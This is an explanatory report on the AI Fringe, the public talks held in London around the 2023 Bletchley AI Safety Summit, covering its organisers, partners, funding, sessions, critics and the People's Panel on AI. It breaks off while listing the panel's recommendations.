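# The AI Fringe: public events around the 2023 Bletchley AI Safety Summit

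## What was the AI Fringe, and who organised and paid for it?

The AI Fringe was a week of public talks and panel discussions about artificial intelligence, held in the United Kingdom from 30 October to 3 November 2023. Most sessions took place at the British Library in London. *Secretary of State speech to AI fringe*, by Michelle Donelan, then science and technology secretary, also mentions events in Oxford, Cambridge, Bristol and Edinburgh. People could attend in person or watch online, and the organisers put recordings on YouTube. In Britain, a "fringe" is the set of unofficial events held around a large official one, such as a party conference or an arts festival. The official event here was the AI Safety Summit, which the UK government hosted at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre, on 1 and 2 November.

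The summit was invitation-only, and its guests were ministers and heads of government, senior figures from technology companies, and some representatives of civil society, such as charities, campaign groups, trade unions and research institutes. They focused on the risks of "frontier AI", which Faculty's *The first AI Fringe* (2023) defines as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones available. The objectives in the UK Government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) included safety measures for individual organisations and joint research on evaluating what models can do. Partnership on AI's *UK AI Safety Summit* records that 28 countries and the European Union issued the Bletchley Declaration on the first day, pledging to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety.

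The Fringe was open to the public and had a wider agenda than the summit. *The UK AI Safety Summit and Fringe* (2023), by Clifford Chance, a law firm that helped to organise the Fringe, mentions democracy, bias, the future of work and access to justice among the subjects.

### Milltown Partners and the origin of the event

Milltown Partners, a communications and public affairs firm, convened the Fringe. Its entry in the consultancy directory Best in Brussels, *Milltown Partners* (2026), describes an employee-owned business with more than 180 staff in London, Brussels, Dublin, San Francisco, New York and Washington. Its Brussels team advises clients on shaping policy, tracks political developments for them, introduces them to officials and politicians, and runs polls and focus groups to find out which arguments work. In its profile on the recruitment site Built In, *Milltown Partners*, the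 firm says its clients include technology companies and their founders, global businesses and prominent individuals. Such a firm has the contacts to assemble a policy conference. It also earns its money from companies with a stake in how governments treat technology, so its finances and client list are relevant to interpreting the event.

Little is on record about who inside Milltown did the work. In a diary of the week on the website of the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, Gina Neff mentions meeting Aidan Peppin of Milltown at a dinner and describes Peppin as "one of the forces behind this week's Fringe summit", but does not name the others.

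The date of the first announcement is also unclear. Donelan opened the government's formal engagement on the summit in early September 2023. The Fringe was public by 26 October at the latest, when Faculty, a British company that builds AI systems for other organisations, wrote of the event's "launch" and sent readers to a registration page.

The organisers gave overlapping reasons for holding the Fringe. Faculty's co-founder Angie Ma thought the government was right to concentrate on the newest models, but said that a summit of governments can admit only so many people, while many others in society, universities and business had something to add. Clifford Chance wrote of wanting to include as many views as possible. In *Perspectives from the AI Fringe* (2024), the report that Fringe organisations published a few months later (the Perspectives paper), civil society contributors said the Fringe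 arose partly to increase the representation of the public and civil society in a discussion that the summit had started.

The foreword to the Perspectives paper also lists showcasing the UK's AI sector among the Fringe's aims. In King's College London's *AI Fringe hosts King's artificial intelligence experts* (2023), Sana Khareghani of Responsible AI UK, a national research programme, expressed a similar hope for British research. People who thought the summit too narrow and people who wanted to promote British AI could therefore both support the Fringe.

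The Perspectives paper sets out three formal goals:

- to gather what companies, civil society and academics think about making AI safe and beneficial;
- to provide a platform for all communities, including historically underrepresented ones;
- to enhance understanding of AI and its impacts, so that organisations can harness its benefits.

The last goal covers only benefits to organisations, but the foreword widens it to include people and society. None of the goals has a target, such as a number of attendees or a share of speakers from underrepresented groups, so it is hard to judge whether the Fringe met them. The goals also don't include changing the summit's agenda or conclusions.

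### The partner organisations

Milltown organised the Fringe with a group of "partners". The partner page of the Perspectives paper consists of 24 web links, one of which leads to Milltown's own site, so there were 23 other partners. They fall into the following groups.

| Kind | Number | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 10 | Accenture (consulting), Barclays (banking), Bureau Bureau, Clifford Chance (law), Faculty (applied AI), Ginkgo Bioworks (biotechnology), Google DeepMind (AI development), Milltown Partners, Phoenix Court (venture capital), Workday (business software) |
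| Industry bodies | 2 | Startup Coalition, techUK |
| Standards body | 1 | British Standards Institution |
| Charities, non-profits and policy institutes | 7 | Ada Lovelace Institute, Center for Democracy and Technology, Colorintech, Institute for the Future of Work, Mozilla, Open Data Institute, Partnership on AI |
| Academies and research bodies | 4 | Alan Turing Institute, British Academy, Responsible AI UK, Royal Academy of Engineering |

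Companies and their trade associations make up half of the list. Google DeepMind is the only developer of frontier models on it. OpenAI and Anthropic are absent, although Faculty, one of the organising companies, called OpenAI "our partner" in its preview of the week. The list includes no trade union or general consumer organisation. The Institute for the Future of Work, a research body, comes closest to representing employees.

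The number of organisations is slightly uncertain. The partner page links to 24, but Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies, universities and civil society groups together on AI policy, put the number at 25. The page has no link for Connected by Data or Promising Trouble, although both contributed to the Perspectives paper and Connected by Data was on the editorial team. Adding both to the 24 would give 26, not 25. The 24 links are best treated as the published list, which may omit one or two organisations that did real work.

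Partners were involved to different degrees. Faculty called itself a "founding partner". Clifford Chance said that it had helped to organise the week and was the only law firm among the partners. Partnership on AI wrote mainly about its staff taking part in events. The Perspectives paper does not state how an organisation became a partner, what it had to contribute, or what it received in return.

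### Money

No public budget or list of sponsors for the 2023 Fringe has come to light. The Perspectives paper contains neither, and the accounts by Clifford Chance, Faculty and Partnership on AI mention no payments. It is therefore unclear who paid for the rooms, the filming and Milltown's staff time. Organisations described as partners may have contributed money, staff time or a panel, or only lent their names. The Perspectives paper does name the bodies that supported the People's Panel on AI, a group of eleven members of the public who followed the week.

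Contributions in kind are better documented. The AI Standards Hub, a UK body that works on technical standards for AI, organised a panel on standards for responsible AI on 31 October, according to its *Standards for responsible AI (AI Fringe)* (2023). One of the speakers came from the British Standards Institution, a Fringe partner. Faculty supplied its chief executive, Marc Warner, and the head of its fellowship programme as panellists. Warner was due to speak alongside Shaheen Sayed, who ran Accenture's business in the UK, Ireland and Africa, so two of that session's speakers were from partner companies.

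After the event, Faculty edited the industry section of the Perspectives paper, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, edited the civil society section. Responsible AI UK gathered the academic views through roundtables and interviews. None of the organisations put a figure on the staff time this took. The civil society contributors said that much of the work the Fringe had highlighted relied on good will, without proper support. They were describing their sector in general, not the Fringe's accounts, but lending staff is harder for a small charity than for a bank or a consultancy.

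OpenUK's *AI Fringe* (2023) lists a talk on open-source AI at the British Library on 2 November as "Free". One listing cannot establish that every session in every city was free, but it fits the foreword's description of a discussion deliberately open to the public. If the rest of the week was also free, ticket sales cannot have covered the costs, and the money must have come from Milltown, partners or someone else, in proportions that nobody has published.

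A partner could also have been a client of Milltown, a tie that lobbying registers might show. The PRCA, the trade body for public relations firms, publishes a quarterly register of the clients that paid participating firms for public affairs work. *Register for 1st September 2023* (2025) runs to 1 December 2023, so it covers the week of the Fringe. It lists Google as a client of the consultancy Public First, and the AI company Stability AI as a client of another consultancy, Inline Policy. Milltown, which would fall between MHP Group and Morrison Media in the alphabetical list, has no entry. The firm did not report its clients there, so the register does not show who they were.

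The UK's statutory register of consultant lobbyists is a separate record and would be the next place to check. It covers direct approaches to ministers and the most senior officials on a client's behalf, so even a complete entry would give a partial picture. It would not list a company that bought only communications advice.

Mozilla, a Fringe partner, is among Milltown's key clients in the 2026 directory entry, but Best in Brussels' *Milltown Partners* (2025) names no Fringe partners. Both lists include the jobs website Indeed, which was not a partner, though Faculty's preview listed an Indeed employee on a Fringe panel about skills. In Ireland, Lobbying.ie's *Milltown Partners Group Limited (Milltown Partners)* shows that the firm arranged meetings with officials for the software company Intuit, which was not a partner either. Because the directory lists date from 2025 and 2026 and name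 only selected clients, they do not establish whether Mozilla, Indeed or anyone else was paying Milltown in October 2023.

### What "independent" meant

Lucy Smith (2023) described the Fringe as run "completely independently" from the summit in *AI Fringe*, a notice on the AI news site AIhub. The Perspectives paper also calls it a separate event. Nothing on record suggests that the government chose the speakers, set the topics or paid the bills, and the Fringe was independent in that organisational sense.

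The Fringe was nonetheless on friendly terms with the government. Donelan spoke on the first morning, thanked Milltown and called events of this kind "absolutely crucial" to making the voices of broader society heard. On 2 November the DRCF (2023), the forum through which Britain's digital regulators coordinate their work, held a panel with officials from the competition, communications, financial and data protection regulators. Khareghani, who spoke for Responsible AI UK about its part in the week, had earlier headed the government's Office for Artificial Intelligence. Partnership on AI was a Fringe partner and also chaired a summit roundtable on what national policymakers should do. Official participation does not show that the government controlled the Fringe, since an event meant to inform policy has good reason to invite policymakers. The organisers presented the Fringe as a complement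 to the Bletchley summit rather than a rival to it, and the government welcomed it on those terms.

The Fringe was independent of government, but it had ties to the AI industry. Google DeepMind, which helped to organise it, built the kind of models whose risks the summit was held to discuss. The dinner in Neff's diary gives some idea of how closely people from industry and research mixed. DeepMind's head of policy and a partner at the investment firm Radical Ventures hosted it, and the guests included Peppin, an associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Berkeley researcher Deb Raji. The dinner is not evidence that a company steered the programme, and the Perspectives paper does not identify who had the final say over sessions and speakers. Milltown Partners appears to have kept at least the name, since its later listing *AI Fringe x techUK*, an invitation to a discussion of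 the 2026 summit in India, carries the line "Presented by Milltown Partners".

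## What was discussed during the week, and who spoke?

The main programme ran for five days at the British Library, which was dealing with a cyberattack at the time. Smith gives the theme of each day. The newsletter *Data Policy Digest* lists the sessions its staff could find on film or in transcript. Its publisher, Connected by Data, was one of the groups that edited the Perspectives paper.

| Day | Theme | Main subjects | Keynote speakers |
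|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 30 October | AI for everyone | Hype, inequality, inclusivity, responsible research | Michelle Donelan, Harriet Harman, Ottoline Leyser |
| Tuesday 31 October | Defining AI safety in practice | The meaning of safety, standards, evaluating AI | Francine Bennett, Andy Parsons |
| Wednesday 1 November | AI, biology, people, culture and climate | Biotechnology, creative industries, public involvement, climate | Marcus Bokkerink, Anna Marie Wagner |
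| Thursday 2 November | Work, safety, law and democracy | Jobs and skills, engineering, elections, bias, open source, regulation | Gabriela Ramos |
| Friday 3 November | What next for AI? | The summit and what should follow it | None listed |

Written accounts cover some sessions in detail and give only the title or subject of others.

### Monday: AI for everyone

Donelan began with the benefits of AI. She cited Brainomix, an Oxford company whose software shares information between hospitals and has almost halved the time patients spend in one hospital before moving to another. She also cited AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind programme that predicted the structures of 200 million proteins.

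Donelan then argued that the uncertainty of frontier risks was a reason to act on them. The government had published a summary of the risks the week before, covering loss of control over AI, misuse by rogue actors and damage to society. Donelan said some of these risks were already causing harm, while nobody knew if, how or when others would materialise. "The greatest risk of all is us doing nothing," she said. A new AI Safety Institute would test models and research safety methods, and she said governments had to agree on a common approach at Bletchley because AI crosses borders. The speech did not settle how much attention the uncertain risks deserved compared with the harms already happening.

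The panel on hype focused more on business. According to Faculty's *AI safety and future of work* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz argued that customers would increasingly demand transparency, so the company that used AI in a completely trustworthy way would "win this race". Shaheen Sayed of Accenture called for government and business to work together on regulation. Faculty's Marc Warner wanted progress "at the right pace". Before the event, he had told Faculty's interviewer that narrow AI applications are safer because people set their goals in advance. His example was forecasting when hospital patients will go home so that staff can free up beds.

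Harman, a Labour MP, spoke on "designing for the margins", meaning design that starts from the people a technology would otherwise serve badly. Harman also joined a panel on inequality with Adrian Joseph, a board member of the insurer Direct Line, and Linda Bonyo, founder of the African legal technology organisation Lawyers Hub. Gina Neff's *AI Safety Summit Diary* (2023) records Bonyo's main point. After describing the journey to get into the UK for these discussions, Bonyo asked about the other 10,000 African lawyers who cannot get a visa.

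Leyser, then head of the national research funder UK Research and Innovation, gave a keynote on responsible research. In the same session, Responsible AI UK held a panel chaired by the entrepreneur Martha Lane Fox. Neff heard the panel but left for another event before the keynote. The panellists had consulted people around the UK and warned that discussions of responsible AI could overlook regional economies. Lane Fox cited meetings in Doncaster, which had shown how unevenly prepared different places were. In its announcement of the session, *Responsible AI Research* (2023), Responsible AI UK also promised a comparison with the summit's outputs, although the summit was still two days away.

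### Tuesday: what "safety" should mean

Francine Bennett, interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, gave a keynote on defining AI safety. A panel on the same subject discussed what AI governance could learn from fields that already have safety rules. According to Smith, the panel looked at how such systems earn trust by managing a broad range of risks, "not just the most extreme".

Bennett's institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute, argued for a broad definition of safety in its own publications. It distinguishes harms with good evidence behind them, such as AI systems that reproduce biases, from harms that are difficult or impossible to prove, such as mass unemployment or a threat to humanity's existence. It argues that if governments defined safety mainly by extreme risks, all existing AI systems would fall outside international governance, and money and attention would go only to speculative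 problems. The institute's *Lessons from relevant sectors for AI safety* (2023) adds that developers had already built foundation models, the large models that underlie many different products, into search engines, office software and language-learning apps with millions of users, so a fault in one model can affect people in many settings well before anything catastrophic happens.

Other industries do not expect to remove risk altogether. Their regulators and engineers decide which harms are never acceptable, and how severe and likely other harms can be before they become intolerable. In the week after the Fringe, Zoe Porter, a safety researcher at the University of York, applied this thinking to AI in *Reflections on AI Governance in 2023* (Porter, 2023). She also asked who bears the risk and who benefits, since the overall risk can be tolerable even when risks and benefits are unfairly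 shared.

Porter's discussion of human control shows what a narrow definition could miss. Health services often plan to leave the final decision about a patient to a doctor. Early indications are that a doctor who accepts an AI system's recommendation, even a nonstandard one, has some protection from legal liability, which gives doctors a reason to defer to the system in borderline cases. Human control could shrink in this way even if no AI system escapes it.

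Those who supported the summit's focus did not deny present harms. Angie Ma of Faculty, for instance, favoured a division of labour between the summit and the Fringe. According to Faculty, Warner praised governments for discussing the problem before it arrived and asked listeners to imagine that governments had done the same with global warming. This is a serious answer to the charge of speculation, because waiting for complete evidence of a severe and hard-to-reverse harm may mean acting too late.

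The institute's warning that every existing system would escape governance applies if safety is defined only by extreme outcomes. The summit focused on a kind of model, frontier AI, which includes the most advanced models already in use, so the warning does not apply to its definition. Donelan's list of subjects for the summit also included misinformation, deepfakes and global inequality, so the government's position was broader than its critics sometimes implied.

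In the Perspectives paper, civil society groups argued that the AI Safety Institute's focus on frontier AI left out many systems that could profoundly affect people, including tools that give the public advice on pensions and tax. They also said that laboratory tests miss risks that arise only when people use a system in a particular place, such as a hospital. They pointed to transport and medical devices as models for regulation, where companies must make a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a product is safe for its intended use.

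Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs and a former deputy prime minister, differed from both camps. Connected by Data lists him in a Tuesday conversation on "why we need this conversation". Hogg (2023), in *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears*, reports remarks Clegg made at "an event in London" just before the summit. The timing suggests that this was the Fringe, but Hogg does not name the event. Clegg compared fears about AI with earlier panics over video games, radio and the bicycle, and said that critics were trying to outdo each other with outlandish theories. He said that people had predicted ten years earlier that automation would leave no truck drivers, and that the United States was now short of them. He also warned against regulating too early.

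A failed forecast about lorries is a reason to be careful about predicting dates, but it is weak evidence about whether general-purpose models are dangerous. Clegg also had a commercial interest in the answer. Meta had released its Llama 2 model openly that July, and critics worried that bad actors would misuse it.

Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist who co-founded the Open Data Institute, was sceptical for another reason. In a discussion with the Conservative MP Chloe Smith that Neff attended, he said that frontier models are not conscious and will not become so. This answers a popular fear but not the risks on Donelan's list, because criminals can misuse a model whether or not it is conscious. The panellists also described AI as a complex risk that could affect many public services, and Shadbolt wanted schools to teach children a new kind of "digital civics".

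People who doubted extreme risk favoured different policies. Civil society groups wanted new laws on the harms of existing systems, while Clegg wanted governments to hold back. The industry section of the Perspectives paper fell between the two. Its contributors thought talk of exceptional future scenarios distracted from the everyday effects of AI. They asked the government to put present concerns first, partly to encourage people to adopt AI, while still providing for existential risks.

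Standards are one way to turn a general idea of safety into something a company can check. The AI Standards Hub put together Tuesday's panel on standards, which covered frontier AI, more ordinary systems and international cooperation. Hollie Hamblett of Consumers International represented consumers, who had no representative among the Fringe partners. The other speakers were Tim McGarr of the British Standards Institution, Cristina Muresan of the University of Cambridge, Adam Leon Smith of the technology firm Dragonfly and Chanell Daniels of Digital Catapult, an innovation agency.

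### Wednesday: biology, culture, climate and consumers

The summit opened at Bletchley on Wednesday, while the Fringe turned to specific uses of AI. Anna Marie Wagner of Ginkgo Bioworks, a Fringe partner, gave a keynote on the history of DNA, and a panel discussed AI in biotechnology. Other sessions covered climate and public involvement in AI governance.

The academic section of the Perspectives paper, which drew partly on contributions to the Fringe, gives some idea of the concerns about creative work and climate. It describes three possible futures for the creative industries, taken from the researchers De Cremer, Bianzino and Falk. In the first, people use AI to work faster. In the second, machines crowd out talented creators. In the third, machine-made work is poor enough that buyers pay more for work by humans. On climate, the academics said that most AI developers do not treat environmental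 sustainability as a direct concern, and called for accurate accounting of AI's carbon footprint.

Marcus Bokkerink, chair of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), gave the day's best-documented speech. The fullest summary comes from a critic, Ayesha Bhatti, in *CMA Chair Falls Into The Trap Of AI Fear-Mongering*. Bokkerink said that AI could "supercharge" harms to consumers and to competition, and gave four examples:

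- a travel site that ranks hotels by the commission it earns could use AI to make its results look personal and trustworthy;
- AI could produce fake reviews;
- advertisers could use it to target and manipulate people;
- chatbots could give wrong answers in a convincing tone.

Bokkerink added that without competition, companies would have little reason to reduce their models' errors.

Bhatti replied that all four problems are older than modern AI, that the CMA itself uses AI to detect fake reviews, and that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI already compete fiercely. AI could still make old problems worse, so the first objection is weak. Bhatti made a better point about the travel site, which was that a rule requiring businesses to disclose their commissions would protect customers whether or not a site used AI. Bhatti concentrated on Bokkerink's warnings, but the outline in James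 (2024), in *Consumers, Competition and Artificial Intelligence*, shows that Bokkerink also covered the opportunities of digital markets, the CMA's existing work and a set of proposed principles for AI.

### Thursday: work, law and democracy

On the subject of work, the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *AI Fringe Day 4* (2023) lists speakers from the Institute for the Future of Work, the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the CIPD, the professional body for human resources staff. Paul Dongha, head of data and AI ethics at Lloyds Banking Group, joined the panel on skills. According to Faculty, Dongha had spent a lot of time reassuring colleagues who work with data that they were not about to lose their jobs. Dongha said that any deployment of AI was "a co-pilot" that helped people to be more productive, and that companies and governments could control how it spread. Anne-Marie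 Imafidon, who runs Stemettes, an organisation that encourages girls and young women into science and technology, also urged optimism about the jobs people would end up doing.

Employers can make the choice Dongha described, but nothing obliges them all to do so. In the Perspectives paper, civil society groups asked the government to consult immediately on a bill covering AI at work, and to commit to consulting affected workers and their representatives.

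Gabriela Ramos, UNESCO's head of social and human sciences, gave a keynote on democratic institutions and processes, and a panel discussed elections and misinformation. The Perspectives paper expressed particular concern about women in politics and journalism. It said that online abuse was already driving women out of public life and that AI-generated images and video could spread that abuse faster.

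Law came up in a session on fairness and bias and in the digital regulators' panel, where DRCF chief executive Kate Jones introduced the forum's work. At midday, Peter Cihon of GitHub, a platform where programmers share code, and Amanda Brock of OpenUK, which promotes open technology, discussed open-source AI. OpenUK's description of the session covers risks and legal liability as well as benefits, but both speakers came from organisations with an interest in openness, and the listing includes no critics of open-source AI.

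### Friday: what next for AI?

The summit was over by Friday, and several people involved in it came to the library. Matt Clifford (the prime minister's representative for the summit), Angela McLean (the government's chief scientific adviser) and Peter Kyle (Labour's shadow technology secretary) appeared in the closing panels. Bonyo returned for a discussion with British and American officials, and the People's Panel presented its conclusions.

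Bennett and Lila Ibrahim, chief operating officer of Google DeepMind, had both attended the summit and discussed it with the journalist Melissa Heikkilä. According to Faculty, Bennett argued that the week's declarations now had to become "hard legislation and laws", backed by enough capacity to make the technology work for people. Ibrahim agreed that action was needed, but Faculty does not report her asking for legislation. She said that open discussion was making accountability more prominent, and that no single country, company or sector could do the job alone.

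### Events outside the British Library

The Institute for the Future of Work ran an all-day Fringe event with Warwick Business School at the Shard in London on 1 November. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's announcement, *IFOW x AI Fringe Summit* (2023), contrasted the event's focus on how AI was already changing work with the "ephemeral 'x-risk'" of godlike AI that delegates would discuss at Bletchley. Sessions covered regulation, the creative industries, and health and wellbeing.

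On the same day, Science Gallery London hosted a panel on AI ethics and governance. The gallery's *Watch again* (2023) lists the speakers as the technology strategist Rachel Coldicutt, Rachel Adams of the African think tank Research ICT Africa, Jennifer Beroshi of Google DeepMind and Sanjay Modgil of King's College London. The panel was part of both the gallery's own AI season and the Fringe. King's College London lists a second Fringe event at the gallery, where Gabrielle Samuel questioned the assumptions behind the promise that AI will solve climate change.

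David Leslie of Queen Mary University of London led a Fringe event there on 2 November. The university's *Professor David Leslie Leads AI Fringe Event* (2023) describes the event's focus on children's rights and data justice, meaning fairness in how organisations collect and use data about people. Ramos gave a keynote at this event too. According to Big Innovation Centre's *AI at a Turning Point*, the organisers planned to livestream the day as part of the Fringe and to launch eight workbooks updating the official guidance on AI ethics and safety in the public sector.

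All these events were in London. Donelan had also mentioned Oxford, Cambridge, Bristol and Edinburgh, but Connected by Data's list includes no sessions there, perhaps because nobody filmed any. The Oxford Internet Institute held a conference on AI regulation during the summit. The University of Oxford's *Risks, regulation* does not call it a Fringe event, though the discussion was similar. Helen Margetts, who also took part in the Bletchley meetings, worried that the focus on existential risk would frighten people unnecessarily, but she wanted research into long-term dangers alongside immediate ones.

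### Gaps in the line-up

Donelan, Clifford, Bennett and Ibrahim took part in both the Fringe and the summit, and Hogg expected Clegg to attend the summit too. People who had not been invited to the summit also spoke at the Fringe.

Researchers who regard extreme AI risks as urgent are hard to find in the programme. Donelan told Monday's audience that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who has warned about such risks, would speak later in the week. Connected by Data does not list him at any Fringe session, however, so it is unclear whether he did. He and Bennett spoke on a Chatham House panel about the summit, but nothing identifies that panel as part of the Fringe. The main recorded arguments for the summit's priorities came from a minister and from Faculty, a company that sells AI services.

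Google DeepMind and Meta sent speakers, but these accounts name no speakers from OpenAI or Anthropic and no trade union officials, even in the Thursday sessions on work. Connected by Data names only some of the panellists, so others may have taken part. Its list of sessions at the library includes none on military AI, and children's rights received sustained attention only at Queen Mary.

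## Did the Fringe give a voice to people left out of the summit?

On 30 October 2023, as the Fringe opened at the British Library, more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. They complained that the summit had "marginalised" the workers and communities most affected by AI. Three groups coordinated the letter: Connected by Data, which campaigns to give communities more say over data and AI; the Trades Union Congress (TUC), a federation of 48 British unions; and Open Rights Group, which campaigns on privacy and free expression online.

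### The open letter and the government's case

In the full text, on the TUC's website, the signatories called the summit a closed-door event that had involved civil society only selectively. They thought its agenda dwelt on remote existential risks from frontier AI while the companies building it tried to shape the rules. They wanted attention for harms already happening, such as algorithms that fire workers, lenders that profile applicants by postcode, and discredited predictive policing.

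The signatories asked for affected communities and a wide range of experts to have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table", both at Bletchley and in the work that followed. They did not specify a number of seats or a particular law. The letter came two days before the summit, too late to change it much, but it attracted publicity. The organisers' own list of coverage, *AI Summit Open Letter media appearances* (2023), has 49 entries, including the BBC's evening television news.

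Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'* lists signatories including Amnesty International, the unions Unite and Unison, and union federations from the United States and Europe. People who had advised the government on AI also signed, including Tabitha Goldstaub, who had chaired its AI Council, and Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge.

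No direct government reply to the letter is known, but ministers and officials had already addressed most of its points. According to Verdict, Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, had said earlier in October that the venue had room for only about 100 people. Sunak defended the agenda in a speech on 26 October. According to Computer Weekly, he said that people did not need to lose sleep over existential risks at that point, but that governments had to prepare because the consequences would be so serious. He also asked how the government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand.

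Much of the dispute about who should attend the summit was about its purpose. If the summit had to concentrate on frontier models, specialists in those models had a better claim to the limited places than a trade union did. The signatories did not accept that it had to concentrate on those models.

The guest list was also more varied than the phrase "closed door" suggests. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit: confirmed attendees* (2023) names 46 bodies under academia and civil society, and 40 in a separate list made up mostly of companies. Many of the 46 are universities or think tanks, but they also include critics of the industry such as the Algorithmic Justice League and the AI Now Institute. AI Now had signed the open letter, and its executive director, Amba Kak, told government leaders and company executives on the summit's second day that a handful of firms risked entrenching their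 dominance over the economy (Kak, *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, 2023). The list contains no trade union, however, so the complaint about exclusion was better justified for workers than for civil society as a whole.

The UK government also pointed to its consultation before the summit. Its *AI Safety Summit: summary of pre-Summit engagement* (2023) counts 24 events, most with ministers present, and says that hundreds of people and organisations took part. The government's partners included the Royal Society, the Alan Turing Institute and the trade body techUK. Some of the events dealt with subjects the summit would leave out. The British Academy's *Possibilities of AI for the public good* (2023) summarises one of these, a private roundtable between officials and academic experts.

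The government called this programme a "truly inclusive public dialogue". In *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 2* (2023), Tim Davies of Connected by Data objected that it had involved few, if any, direct discussions with the public. The government's summary reported a view that public scepticism was slowing the adoption of AI and that more communication about its benefits would help. Davies thought trust would have to come from open conversation, since people who learn more about a technology may reasonably trust it less.

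### Critics inside the Fringe

Some of the letter's supporters also helped run the Fringe. Cantwell-Corn's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* lists Mozilla and the Open Data Institute, both Fringe partners, among the signatories. It also lists Consumers International, which sent a speaker to Tuesday's panel on standards. Connected by Data coordinated the letter and ran the People's Panel at the Fringe.

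Ten of the 24 organisations on the Fringe's published partner list also had places at the summit, including Google DeepMind, Faculty, the Ada Lovelace Institute and Mozilla. The Fringe gave these ten a second platform, but it mattered more to partners without a place at the summit, such as the Institute for the Future of Work and Colorintech.

### The rival events

Some critics organised their own events. Rachel Coldicutt, who also spoke on the Fringe panel at Science Gallery London, set up the AI and Society Forum through the organisation Promising Trouble. Coldicutt wanted it to serve campaigners, activists and people with direct experience of AI's effects, especially those without a big institution behind them. In *AI Safety is a Social Problem* (2023), Coldicutt wrote that civil society groups had spent the summer trying to widen the summit's scope and make it more transparent, and had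 clearly failed. The press release announcing the summit had quoted five companies and nobody from a university or civil society group.

The Forum was a free event at the Wellcome Collection in London on 31 October. In *Let's Make AI Work for 8 Billion People Not 8 Billionaires* (2023), Coldicutt counted 150 attendees, 40 contributors and 18 sessions, on subjects such as AI at borders, bias and labour organising. Australia's industry and science minister, Ed Husic, came for a side conversation.

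Trade unionists had a platform there, unlike in the recorded Fringe programme. Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit review* reports a talk by Mary Towers, a TUC policy officer, on software that recruits, directs and assesses workers. Towers argued that collective agreements between unions and employers were the best way to govern such software, because the two sides can adapt them quickly as the technology changes. Abeba Birhane of the Mozilla Foundation said at another session that talk of human extinction had no scientific basis and helped companies evade responsibility for present harms.

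*What would an alternative AI Summit look like?* (Freeguard, 2023) describes how Connected by Data put that question to participants at the Forum. The organisers offered 12 challenges from a parliamentary committee, ranging from bias to existential risk, and a few of their own. Participants felt the challenges were about things rather than people. They chose five themes, none of them from the committee's list: people power, equity, democracy, economic growth and regulatory capture, which is the risk that companies come to control their regulators. Asked for a five-word message to Bletchley, one person answered "I don't feel represented there". Another thought discussions of AI had become dangerously polarised.

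A coalition led by The Citizens, a non-profit journalism organisation, livestreamed the People's AI Summit on 30 October. Clara Maguire, executive director of The Citizens, rejected the idea of technology companies reporting to world leaders on their own voluntary commitments. The Citizens' *AI Experts, Civil Society, Advocates and Tech Leaders Call Out AI Safety* (2023) lists the organisers' four demands: competition strong enough to break up monopolies, regulation that puts privacy and safety first, tougher oversight to prevent discrimination, and emergency action by platforms against election disinformation.

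Anyone could watch The Citizens' *The People's AI Summit*, but its speakers were mostly established researchers, lawyers and campaigners, plus two filmmakers. One of them, Kak, went to Bletchley two days later. The event gave critics a platform without industry partners, but it did less for people who had no platform at all.

### The People's Panel on AI

The People's Panel was the Fringe's most direct attempt to include people with no professional stake in AI. Connected by Data organised the panel, and Hopkins Van Mil announced in *Bringing people together on a topic that affects us all* (2023) that it would facilitate the discussions. The panel used deliberation, in which participants learn about a subject, question experts and weigh the arguments together before reaching conclusions.

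The organisers recruited members by sortition, a lottery balanced so that the group resembles the wider population. The Sortition Foundation wrote to people on an opt-in list, and *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 1* (Davies, 2023) reports that more than 490 expressed interest. The foundation then drew 12 names at random within set categories. Half were women and half men, their ages ran from 22 to 70, and they came from towns and rural areas across England. Some felt able to explain how AI works, while others were completely new to it. Tennison and Davies mention retired engineers, carers, civil servants and tearoom owners among the members in *Let's give people power over AI*.

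All 12 joined an introductory video call on 25 October, but the final list of members has only 11 names. The organisers' bulletins do not explain the difference.

The Mozilla Foundation was the panel's main funder. The Kavli Centre for Ethics, Science, and the Public and the Accelerate Programme for Scientific Discovery also contributed, and the Ada Lovelace Institute paid for an independent evaluation. Connected by Data later said that such a panel costs a small percentage of an event's budget, but gave no figures.

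#### What the members did

The members arrived in London on Tuesday 31 October and began with the AI they already knew, such as smart speakers, facial recognition and food delivery apps. At the British Library they heard Nick Clegg of Meta, then Nigel Shadbolt and Chloe Smith. Birhane joined them for an hour of reflection at the end of the day.

On Wednesday, members of the People's Panel on AI tried generative AI tools. *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 3* (Davies, 2023) describes a session in which ChatGPT named Boris Johnson as prime minister because its information stopped in January 2022. Many members had not realised that such models learn from data with a cutoff date. Members also talked one-to-one with scientists at the Hopes and Fears Lab, a pop-up cardboard space. At a Fringe session on public voice, they asked the speakers whether discussions should start from what is good for society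 rather than from the technology.

On Thursday, members considered who should do what. They attended the Fringe session on work, watched recordings of the summit's plenary and questioned four experts, including Katie Arthur from the government's science and technology department. They also wrote a "postcard from the future" describing 2028 if AI had gone well. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023) lists their hopes, which included better cancer research, affordable housing and less time on screens.

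They spent Friday morning agreeing their recommendations and presented them at 13:30. Davies, in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*, gives all seven:

1. A global governing body for AI that brings together citizens, impartial experts and governments, including those of the global south.
2. A UK system of governance with citizens at the heart of decisions, informed by roundtables of scientists, ethicists, civil society, academia and industry.
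3. Awareness-raising across society about both the opportunities of AI and risks such as social media addiction.
4. A safe transition to working alongside AI, with training that employers might help to fund.
5. A continued national conversation about AI, including keeping the People's Panel.
6. Inclusive collaboration on a vision of life in which AI enhances and balances human needs.
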